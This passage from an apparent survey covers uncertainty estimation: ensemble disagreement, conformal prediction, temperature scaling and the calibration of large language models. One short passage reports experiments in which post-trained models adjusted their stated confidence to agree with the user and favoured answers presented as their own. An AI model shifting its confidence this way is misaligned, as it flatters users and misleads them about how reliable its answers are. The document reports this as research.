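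Kim and colleagues got very different results, with ensembles already outperforming single networks at 300 million parameters per member. The most likely reason is the amount of data. Their networks had less than one word piece of training data per parameter, while the Pythia networks with 405 million parameters had about 740. The choice between one network and several probably depends at least as much on how scarce the data are as on the number of parameters.

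### Cheaper ensembles and what they lose

Several methods avoid training every ensemble member from scratch. Snapshot ensembles repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate in a single training run and save a copy of the network after each cycle. Other methods share most layers between members and train only the last ones separately. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, methods that cover several distinct solutions across the full network consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates.

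Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured what sharing costs by branching their character models. They trained one network part of the way, then continued it twice with the remaining data in different orders. The share of the spread lost was approximately

0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

where b/T is the fraction of training that the members share. Sharing also reduces the computing needed for training:

| Shared part of training | Training compute saved for two members | Spread lost |
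|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 6% | 34% |
| 50% | 25% | 63% |
| 90% | 45% | 82% |

The last row goes beyond the tested range. The experiment also had only one branched network for each size and branching point, and none had more than about 170 million parameters. But the pattern suggests a problem for any method that explores the neighbourhood of one trained network, including averaging along the training path.

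Adapters lose even more of the spread found between independent networks. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original network stays frozen. When the character models branched after 62.5% of training, pairs that continued to train all their weights kept 25% to 38% of the spread of independent networks, while pairs of adapters kept 9% to 18%. The adapter pairs also had a higher loss than a single network that continued training normally. The two kinds of pairs used different training methods, so the small number of trainable weights may not explain the whole difference.

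Developers can also reward ensemble members for disagreeing. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added such a reward to one member of each branched pair, which made the spread 2.3 to 2.7 times as large. But the members' average loss rose by 93% to 106% of the added spread, so the ensemble predicted hardly any better, and in one case slightly worse. A larger spread can therefore reflect nothing more than worse predictions by the members.

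### Copies at different precision

Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested a source of disagreement that needs even less computation. People who run language models on their own computers often use quantised copies, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Khan and T had an 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B answer multiple-choice questions and used its disagreement with a 6-bit copy as a warning score. They measured how often a wrong answer got a higher score than a right one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

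| Warning score | Wrong answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit copy's answer | 68.2% |
| Disagreement with the 6-bit copy | 68.4% |
| Disagreement after changing the order of the options | 73.2% |

The second copy added almost no information beyond the entropy, which can be computed without it. Adding random noise to the weights worked about as well as rounding them, so the result was not specific to quantisation. With a 3-bit copy, the score fell to 41%, worse than chance, because a copy that answers nearly at random disagrees most with confident answers.

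Asking the 8-bit copy again with the options reordered worked better than asking the 6-bit copy, though it needed about a third more memory traffic. A likely explanation is that a rounded copy keeps most of the original's mistakes, while reordering the options exposes answers that depended on their position.

### Collapse in large models

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, argues that disagreement can disappear without the models having learned any more. Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups, averaged the predictions within each group and found that larger groups disagreed less with each other. Suppose networks estimate the chance that a picture shows a cat at 60% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Averages of four networks have a standard deviation of 10 points, and averages of sixteen have one of 5, even though the individual networks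 are unchanged.

Kirsch suspects that a wide network behaves like a group of networks, because it averages over many internal units. In a test on handwritten digits, ensembles of wider networks had less disagreement among their members and about the same accuracy. Disagreement was also lower on pictures of clothing, which the networks had not been trained on. Kirsch then divided one wide network into ten overlapping parts, which disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks.

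This is consistent with the hypothesis but does not prove it, as Kirsch acknowledges. The wider ensembles were also slightly better at telling clothing from digits, even though their members disagreed less on both. The members still disagreed more on unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones, so only the absolute amount of disagreement had become misleading.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that disagreement falls as models grow, but in their language models it fell more slowly than the rest of the epistemic uncertainty. Halving the spread would take about 32 times as many parameters at the fastest rate they measured and several thousand times as many at the slowest. Predictions improved as the spread fell.

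### When agreement says nothing about ignorance

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that disagreement between networks can vanish while epistemic uncertainty remains. In its main example, a hidden coin determines whether an outcome has a 10% or a 90% chance. The available data contain no information about the coin, so the best possible forecast is 50%. Well-trained networks all learn to give that forecast and therefore agree, even though seeing the coin would reduce uncertainty about the outcome by 0.368 nats.

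The paper tested this with ensembles of eight small networks. Their disagreement was 0.231 after 10 training steps and 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368.

The proof assumes that the networks can represent the best forecast and that training reaches it from every random start. Both assumptions are reasonable for a small network trained on many examples of the same simple problem, but neither holds for the language models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, which still disagree with one another and have a large invisible error. Their spread is therefore unlikely to collapse in the same way soon.

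However, the scaling results do not show that language models avoid the problem. Suppose a model must complete the sentence "She was born in" about a woman whom the preceding text barely describes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues would count uncertainty about the year as irreducible, because the text does not contain the answer. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* would count it as epistemic, because someone could look up the year. Even an ensemble with no invisible error under the first definition could not distinguish such a question from a coin toss.

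When the members agree, the 50% forecast and its total uncertainty are still correct. That is enough for people who only need a probability, but not for people who want to know whether looking for more information would be worthwhile.

The same paper shows that disagreement can also be too large. In a linear model with more weights than observations, the data leave some combinations of weights undetermined. Training without weight decay, which the proof assumes, does not change those combinations, so they keep their random starting values. Doubling the scale of the starting values, a setting the developer chooses, doubles the standard deviation of the predictions that depend on those combinations. Enough weight decay would shrink the undetermined combinations towards zero in every member, and the spread they cause would disappear even though the data still did not determine them.

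Whether disagreement is useful in practice is partly an empirical question. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger language model as a stand-in for the truth and tested how well two scores predicted the smaller models' errors on individual words. For the largest models in each family, the scores explained the following shares of the variation in error:

| Family | Spread | Entropy of one model |
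|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 35% | 27% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 27% | 13% |
| Qwen | 54% | 10% |
| Delphi | 35% | 12% |

For the character models, entropy was the better predictor at every size. In the larger models, unlike in the image classifiers that Abe and colleagues studied, the spread added useful information to a single model's entropy, but measuring it required running two or three models instead of one. The test also treated the stronger model's output as correct, so it missed any error that the stronger model also made.

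## Intervals and calibration without opening the model

The spread of an ensemble's predictions leaves out every error its members share. Developers can measure those errors too by comparing a model's predictions with known outcomes in cases kept out of training. Conformal prediction turns such comparisons into intervals with guaranteed coverage, and temperature scaling uses them to correct a classifier's probabilities. Neither method uses the model's weights, so extra parameters make these methods slower only because the model itself takes longer to run.

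### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a seed company has a network that predicts harvests from soil, weather and fertiliser, and has kept 999 plots out of its training. The company wants intervals that miss the true harvest 10% of the time. It can follow the steps that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) give in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*:

1. Train the network on the other plots, then leave it unchanged.
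2. Predict the harvest of each held-out plot and record the size of the miss as that plot's score.
3. Sort the 999 scores and take the one in position 0.9 × (999 + 1) = 900, counting from the smallest.
4. For a new plot, state the prediction plus or minus that score.

If the 900th smallest miss is 1.8 tonnes and the network predicts 9.9 tonnes for a new plot, the interval runs from 8.1 to 11.7 tonnes.

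With n held-out cases and an error rate of α, the position is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. If that is more than n, the interval is infinitely wide. An error rate of 10% therefore requires at least 9 held-out cases, and an error rate of 1% requires at least 99. The farmer with five plots could not use this method. The regression formula gave ±2.1 tonnes by assuming a straight line and normally distributed errors.

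For a classifier, the score can be minus the probability the model gave to the correct class. The result is a set of classes instead of an interval. If the 900th smallest score corresponds to a probability of 10%, a picture rated 87% cat, 12% dog and 1% fox gets the set "cat or dog".

### The guarantee and its proof

The method guarantees that

P(the set contains the true outcome) ≥ 1 − α

if the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. If no two scores are equal, the coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

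*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) includes the short standard proof. The network is fixed, so the same formula gives all 1,000 scores, including the new plot's. Since the plots are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The interval contains the true harvest exactly when the new score is no larger than the 900th smallest held-out score, that is, when its rank is 900 or less. This has probability 900/1,000, or 90%, and ties can only raise it.

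The proof also shows why the formula uses n + 1. With 100 held-out cases, the 90th smallest score would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the method uses the 91st.

The proof does not depend on the model's form, its number of parameters or the distribution of its errors. A model that predicted 5 tonnes for every plot would also get 90% coverage, but with wider intervals. Bayesian intervals lack this guarantee. *SCOPE Before You Sample* (Moslemi, Liang and Shahbaba, 2026) points out that even an exact posterior can give the wrong coverage if the model is wrong.

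The guaranteed 90% is an average over both possible held-out sets and new cases. If one company's held-out plots happen to be easy to predict, its intervals will be too narrow for all later plots. For independent cases without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the coverage from a particular held-out set follows a beta distribution with a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)). The last column of the table applies this to normally distributed misses, for which the ideal interval is ±1.64 standard deviations.

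| Held-out cases | Score used | Standard deviation of coverage | Interval from the middle 90% of held-out sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th | 9 percentage points | ±1.1 to ±2.8 |
| 99 | 90th | 3 percentage points | ±1.4 to ±1.9 |
| 999 | 900th | 0.9 percentage points | ±1.6 to ±1.7 |

A company that wants to be, say, 95% sure of getting at least 90% coverage from its own held-out set can aim for slightly more than 90%.

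### Coverage for groups and individuals

Suppose 80% of the plots are on clay, where the network's misses have a standard deviation of 1 tonne, and 20% are on sand, where they have one of 3 tonnes. Separate intervals would cover both soils equally:

| | Interval on clay | Interval on sand | Coverage on clay | Coverage on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One interval for all plots | ±2.4 | ±2.4 | 98% | 57% |
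| Separate intervals | ±1.6 | ±4.9 | 90% | 90% |

To get separate intervals, the company sorts the clay and sand scores separately and takes a cut-off from each. The guarantee then holds within each group. The groups can also depend on the outcome, so a hospital could give each disease its own cut-off and include that disease in the prediction set for 90% of the patients who have it. But every group needs enough held-out cases. With only five cases of a rare disease, the hospital would have to include that disease in every patient's set.

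Shrinking the groups does not eventually give a guarantee for each individual. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider inputs that vary continuously, so that no exact value has a positive probability. They prove that any method with guaranteed 90% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution of the data, must produce infinitely long intervals at least 90% of the time.

The proof starts with any input and any outcome, such as 612.3 millimetres of rain and an absurd harvest of 1,000 tonnes. Suppose a tiny share ε of plots had exactly this rainfall and this harvest. At that rainfall, the method would have to include 1,000 tonnes at least 90% of the time. But a sample of n plots would contain none of them with probability at least 1 − nε, so the method would almost always receive the same data as if they did not exist. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the method has to include 1,000 tonnes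 even when there are no such plots. The same argument applies to every other harvest.

A method could meet the guarantee without any data by returning every possible harvest 90% of the time and an empty set the rest of the time. According to the theorem, no method that meets the guarantee can be more informative than this, even on smooth and well-behaved data.

Better scores can still bring coverage closer to 90% for each kind of input. One option is to divide each miss by the model's own estimate of the scatter. If the network correctly estimated a scatter of 1 tonne on clay and 3 on sand, this would produce the separate intervals in the table without sorting by soil. Another option is to train a model to predict a lower and an upper limit, then use the held-out cases to move both limits outwards or inwards by the same amount. If the estimates are poor, only the average guarantee remains.

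### When the data change

Suppose normally distributed forecast errors become twice as large in a drought. Intervals that used to cover 90% of harvests would cover 59%. The coverage guarantee does not apply because the drought year is not exchangeable with the years before it. The company would not notice the drop in coverage until harvest.

*Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves a weaker guarantee for cases that depend on one another, such as successive daily readings, with coverage of at least 1 − α minus explicit penalties. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) weights the held-out cases differently, so that recent plots can count for more, for example. Weighting helps only if some held-out cases resemble the new ones, and the held-out cases may include none from a drought.

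### Poor models and unexplained errors

Conformal prediction can correct the width of an interval but not a poor forecast. As Moslemi and colleagues explain, the method moves a threshold and cannot recover features that the model missed. If harvests are about 10 tonnes when the irrigation pump works and 2 tonnes when it fails, a single interval that covers both must include the values in between, which rarely occur. A model that predicts both clusters can produce a set with two separate parts.

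Moslemi and colleagues therefore combine the method with Bayesian sampling. They use held-out cases to find the few directions in weight space that most affect the edge of the prediction set, run MCMC only in those directions, and use a variational approximation for the rest. On six real datasets, this took a median of 89 seconds, compared with 1,171 seconds for sampling all the weights with HMC. Across those datasets and two simulations, the median difference in log loss was 0.002 nats, but in the worst case the faster method was 0.266 nats worse.

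Their default version also uses the same held-out cases to set the final threshold, so the exact guarantee for a finite sample no longer holds. A second version keeps the guarantee by setting aside a separate group of cases. A company would have the same problem if it tried two networks on its 999 plots and kept the one with the smaller misses, so it would need fresh plots to calculate the interval.

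A conformal interval also does not show what causes its width. The ±1.8 tonnes could come from a badly fitted parameter, an unrecorded input or unpredictable weather. Because the interval combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, it cannot show whether more data would help. Modellers need other methods, such as the sensitivity indices used for simulations, to find the parameter responsible.

### Temperature scaling

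A classifier first gives each class a number, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit z by the same positive number T before the conversion:

probability of class k = exp(z_k/T) / sum of exp(z_j/T) over all classes j

The temperature in the cold-posterior experiments changed the distribution over weights. Here it changes only the output probabilities, as in this example with three classes:

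| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability at T = 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Probability at T = 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

Dividing the logits by any positive temperature T leaves them in the same order, so "cat" remains the top choice and accuracy does not change. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out cases. If the network is right on only about two thirds of the pictures to which it assigns 87% confidence, that T will be well above 1.

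Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) tested temperature scaling on image and text classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. To measure calibration error, they sorted predictions into 15 bins by the probability of the top choice. They found the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of correct answers, then averaged the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. For a 110-layer network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, temperature scaling with 5,000 held-out images cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. Finding the temperature T takes a fraction of a second.

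A more flexible correction, which recombined all 100 logits using about 10,000 parameters, overfitted the held-out images and raised the error to 25.5%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective correction of its kind. But *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that two methods that fit a flexible curve to the probabilities consistently did better than temperature scaling on ImageNet.

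Like a single conformal interval, a single temperature can be right on average but wrong for particular groups. If a network is overconfident about foxes and underconfident about cats, raising T reduces the overconfidence about foxes but worsens the underconfidence about cats.

### Are larger image classifiers worse calibrated?

Guo and colleagues found that making a network deeper or wider, with nothing else changed, raised its calibration error. They suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident, and that larger networks can do this to a greater degree. In one training run, the share of wrong answers on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on those images rose.

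The problem was easy to correct. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3% for the 110-layer network and from 4.9% to 2.0% for an old 5-layer one.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families. Some of the newest designs, including vision transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones. Within most families, however, larger models had a slightly higher calibration error on ordinary photographs, even after temperature scaling. In one family, the error was 1.9% for a smaller model and 2.7% for a larger one. On badly damaged photographs, the larger models were usually better calibrated.

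Minderer and colleagues also warn that measured calibration error can be misleading. When each bin contains few predictions, random differences between confidence and accuracy inflate the error, especially for less accurate models. In one comparison, the number of bins determined whether more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated.

A small difference in calibration may also matter less than accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared a large model with a small one whose calibration error was 0.9 percentage points lower but whose error rate was 8 percentage points higher. They assumed that users could set aside doubtful cases, as a doctor might, for a fixed penalty. Under this assumption, the large model was the better choice unless users set aside more than about 70% of cases.

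*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have lower calibration errors across a broad set of image classifiers. It also reports that it could not reproduce Guo and colleagues' finding about network size. However, its check compared two networks of different designs, so it could not test that finding, which came from networks that differed only in depth or width. The calibration errors it measured, about 5% and 6%, agree with the 5.5% and 6.3% that Guo and colleagues measured for the same two designs.

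Newer models can also err in the other direction. Hekler and colleagues compared three recent image classifiers with three older ones and found the recent ones underconfident:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (older) | 81.8% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| ConvNeXt (recent) | 86.2% | 9.4% | 1.6% |

Underconfidence helped when the images changed, because accuracy fell more than confidence did, closing the gap between them. Temperature scaling removed this benefit. On the two most heavily damaged of five sets of images, it raised the calibration error of EVA, another recent model, by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points. The pattern also depended on the subject of the images. On four collections of medical images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether old or new.

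Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as a new hospital scanner. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, with every calibration method tested. For single models, adding a few unrelated pictures to the held-out set made calibration more robust to change, but often somewhat worse on familiar images. Ensembles did best when the researchers calibrated each member before averaging.

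*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) found that, among very small networks, the smallest were the best calibrated and the mid-sized ones were the worst. One mid-sized network had an average confidence of 83% but an accuracy of 72%. The smallest networks were well calibrated largely because they gave every prediction low confidence and got about half of them wrong.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared smaller and larger models that answer questions about medical images. The larger model was better calibrated in 8 of 15 comparisons and worse in 7. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that larger language models tend to be better calibrated.

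Making an image classifier larger seems to harm its calibration somewhat when everything else stays the same, but design and training often matter more. On familiar kinds of images, adjusting the model's confidence with a single fitted number removes most of the harm.

### How far this weakens the trade-off

For neural networks with plenty of labelled data, these methods largely rebut the claim that measuring uncertainty in a complex model takes too much computation. A Bayesian ensemble with 1,000 saved copies needs 1,000 passes for every prediction, whereas conformal prediction with 999 held-out cases needs 999 passes once and then one per prediction. But conformal prediction measures only total error, averaged over cases like the held-out ones, and it does not settle whether such a record is enough to trust a model.

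The methods are much less useful for large simulations. Even the larger budget that Helgeson and colleagues considered would not quite allow 999 runs of PSU3D. More computing would allow more runs, but it would not provide 999 real ice sheets with known outcomes. Modellers could hold out simulation runs and put a conformal interval around an emulator's output, but that interval would not account for the simulation's own errors.

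Holding out cases for calibration also leaves fewer for training. Full conformal prediction avoids this by using every case for both, but it generally has to refit the model for every possible outcome, which is infeasible for a large network.

Conformal prediction can measure a large model's errors as easily as a small one's, but holding out data to do so widens the intervals more when the model has many parameters relative to the amount of data. In the linear regression used earlier to illustrate double descent, holding out half of 200 observations increases the typical error by 3% with 10 parameters, and the intervals widen roughly in proportion. With 90 parameters, the typical error becomes about two and a half times as large. Holding out only 40 observations would limit the larger model's increase to 12%, but the standard deviation of coverage from one held-out set to another would rise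 from 3.0 to 4.6 percentage points.

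## How well large language models report their own uncertainty

Conformal prediction and temperature scaling need held-out cases that resemble the new ones. But people ask large language models about almost anything, and usually nobody has a record of how often the model was right about similar questions. Users therefore need an estimate of uncertainty for each answer.

### Four signals

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Software can average the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get a confidence score for the answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* uses the geometric mean, so an answer whose three tokens had probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50% gets a score of 71%. The score depends on wording as well as facts, so a model that divides its probability between "Paris"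 and "It's Paris" gets a lower score, even though both answers mean the same thing.

Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter. Khan and T converted the entropy of a small model's answers into probabilities of being right, using a curve fitted to other questions. This gave a calibration error of 3.2%, compared with 18.1% for the model's original probabilities.

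Users can also ask the model to give its confidence as a number. Alternatively, a second language model can rate how much doubt the answer conveys through words such as "probably" and "might".

Another option is to ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree in meaning. The answers vary because the model draws its tokens at random. As with an ensemble, this method does not detect a mistake that all the answers share.

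A probe is a small classifier that uses the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing the text, to predict whether an answer is right. Researchers train it on answers they have already marked right or wrong. They can also train a probe to predict how much repeated answers would disagree, so the model doesn't have to generate them.

| Signal | Extra computing per question | Access needed |
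|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | Token probabilities, which some providers withhold |
| Stated confidence | A few more tokens, or a second model to judge the wording | Text only |
| Agreement among repeated answers | One full answer per repetition, plus the comparison | Text only |
| Probe | Almost none after training | Activations, which in practice usually means the weights |

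### Ten answers with three meanings

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a bridge opened. Six answers mean 1932, three mean 1930 and one means 1923, all in different words. Another language model sorts them by meaning, and the semantic entropy is then

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90 nats

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different one. Software that compared only the wording would calculate 2.30 for these answers because it would miss the agreement on 1932.

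A simpler measure is the share of answers in the largest group, here 60%. Entropy also depends on how the other answers are distributed. If the remaining four answers had named four different years, the largest share would still be 60%, but the entropy would rise to 1.23.

Ten answers give only a rough estimate of how often a model gives a particular answer. If the model gives 1932 in 60% of all its answers, the standard error of the estimated share is 15 percentage points with ten answers and 7 with fifty. In tests on six models, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that going from 4 to 16 answers per question, which quadrupled the computing, lowered a measure of calibration error only from 0.44 to 0.34.

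### Calibration without training for it

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions, as Khan and T recount. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 later found that post-training made calibration worse, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

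In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended these tests to open-ended questions about trivia and mathematics. They drew 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

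Their explanation starts from log loss, which base models are trained to minimise. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning for a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the average loss by

0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023 nats

per question. Training should find such an easy improvement if the model can make the adjustment. To do so, it has to start changing its token probabilities at the first word, so it must already be able to predict which meaning its answer will have.

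Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition by training a small adapter for each of several base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's final answers. Models whose adapters predicted this distribution well were also better calibrated. This supports the explanation, though parts of the theory remain unproven.

Step-by-step reasoning violates the condition, because the model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. Base models were underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even though often only a modest share of the 50 attempts produced it.

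The theory also suggests why language models differ from the overconfident image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied. Developers usually stop training a language model before its loss on held-out data rises, but they often keep training an image classifier as long as its accuracy improves, even if its held-out loss is rising.

### How post-training changes calibration

Many of the post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were overconfident. They compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained further on example answers, and one trained on both example answers and pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Only the third was badly calibrated. Training on example answers still rewarded calibration because it used log loss, but the preference training did not reward it.

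*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* found the opposite for Qwen3 models answering multiple-choice questions. Post-training improved both their calibration and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whether confidence was measured by token probabilities, stated numbers or hedging words. The models' reasoning mode improved the results further.

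The two studies measured different things. A base model has had little training in giving a confidence score when asked, so post-training could improve the scores it states while making its repeated answers too uniform. The difference in token probabilities is harder to explain. It may arise because the second study averaged these probabilities over the whole response, including the reasoning, and that average is not the same as the probability of the final answer.

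A model's calibration can also improve while its confidence becomes less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* compared Llama 3.1 70B with a version trained further on human preferences. Calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.33 with the further training, but the chance that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one also fell, from 59% to 50%, which is no better than random. The original model was therefore more useful for deciding which answers to check, despite its worse calibration.

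A model's stated confidence can also depend on factors unrelated to the evidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites experiments in which post-trained models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. In other experiments, models adjusted their confidence to agree with the user.

### Does size matter?

The effect of model size depends on which uncertainty signal is used. Nakkiran and colleagues found no relation between a base model's accuracy, which they used as a stand-in for its scale, and its calibration on open-ended questions. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* found that, among Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally gave better uncertainty estimates through both token probabilities and stated confidence. But the gains levelled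 off, and the 8-billion-parameter model was competitive with larger ones. The uncertainty scores of the two smallest models were often close to random guesses.

The study covered 80 models. On average, hedging words gave about 10% better calibration and ranking than the next best signal. This result depends on the model that judged the wording, which the researchers checked only in a small experiment. For small models, part of the apparent success came from the judge assigning high uncertainty to responses that ignored the instructions, since many of those responses were also wrong.

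Accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the uncertainty estimates. The largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, answered 67% of questions correctly in its reasoning mode, about 15 percentage points below GPT-4.1, but its uncertainty estimates were among the best, while GPT-4.1's were poor.

More parameters do not make a language model's uncertainty harder to measure in the way they do for Bayesian methods. A larger model takes longer to run, but this matters mainly when users need several answers to the same question.

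### Why rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing

A calibrated model can still produce many false statements. If a base model has no information about someone's birthday, calibration requires it to give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, so any date it names will almost certainly be wrong. A reader would notice the problem only by seeing repeated answers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a lower bound on the rate of factual errors in a simplified setting. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Their follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), concludes that some loss of calibration, in the sense of matching the distribution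 of the training text, is desirable, because a post-trained model departs from that distribution when it says "I don't know" instead of naming a date.

Post-training could teach models to abstain, but most benchmarks discourage it. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better however small p is. With a penalty of L points for a wrong answer, the expected score for answering is

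p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p exceeds L/(1 + L). A model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right when the penalty is 1, 75% when it is 3, and 90% when it is 9.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The last three rows apply different penalties to those results:

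| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

The o4-mini model has slightly higher accuracy than the more cautious model, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points, the more cautious model scores higher. With a penalty of 1 point, even the more cautious model scored below zero, so it would have done better by never answering.

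Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested a simple way to reduce errors in four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. All four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who wanted to lead an accuracy ranking would have a reason not to use the method.

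Some researchers propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. This makes the test fairer, but to choose well between guessing and abstaining, the model must still estimate accurately how likely its answer is to be correct.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Models that reason step by step usually get their final training through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it encourages guessing just as benchmarks do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q along with its answer and use the reward

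c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a 50% chance of being right, stating 100% confidence earns 0 on average and stating 50% earns 0.25. In general, the best choice is to state the true probability p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some proper scores lack this second property. If log loss replaced the squared term, the model could earn 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. An honest attempt would earn less than that on average whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

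Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so that many questions were hard or impossible to answer from the text. The table compares stated confidence with other signals. "Ranking" is how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one. The last column is an average over six other sets of questions.

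| Training and signal | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 53% | 54% | 40% |
| Rewarded for right answers, stated confidence | 63.0% | 37% | 50% | 46% |
| Same model, token probabilities of the answer | 63.0% | 36% | 72% | 42% |
| Same model, probe | 63.0% | 10% | 55% | 38% |
| Same model, second network trained as a judge | 63.0% | 7% | 66% | 24% |
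| Also rewarded for calibration, stated confidence | 62.1% | 3% | 69% | 21% |

The new reward cut the calibration error from 37% to 3% and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. On the other questions, it gave slightly higher accuracy than the usual reward (56.2% compared with 53.9%). The judge came closest to matching the new reward's calibration, but it requires training and running a second large network.

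Token probabilities ranked the answers best but were far too high, because the model had usually chosen an answer during its reasoning, before writing it down. Correcting them with held-out questions might make them much more useful. The probe's average confidence was about right, but its scores barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

The calibration error on other questions is still large, at 21%, so the model learned only part of a general skill. A variant for mathematics, which was first trained on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty, was the best calibrated on mathematics problems. But its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly, possibly because the extra examples made it lose earlier abilities.

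*CALIBER* (2026) extends the method by training a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. The earlier estimate could help a user decide whether a question is worth the computing or should go to a larger model. *CALIBER* reports the best balance among the methods it compared for a model with 7 billion parameters, and competitive calibration for one with 30 billion. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards on models with roughly 2 billion to 4 billion parameters. All these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it is uncertain whether the loss of accuracy would stay as small at that scale.

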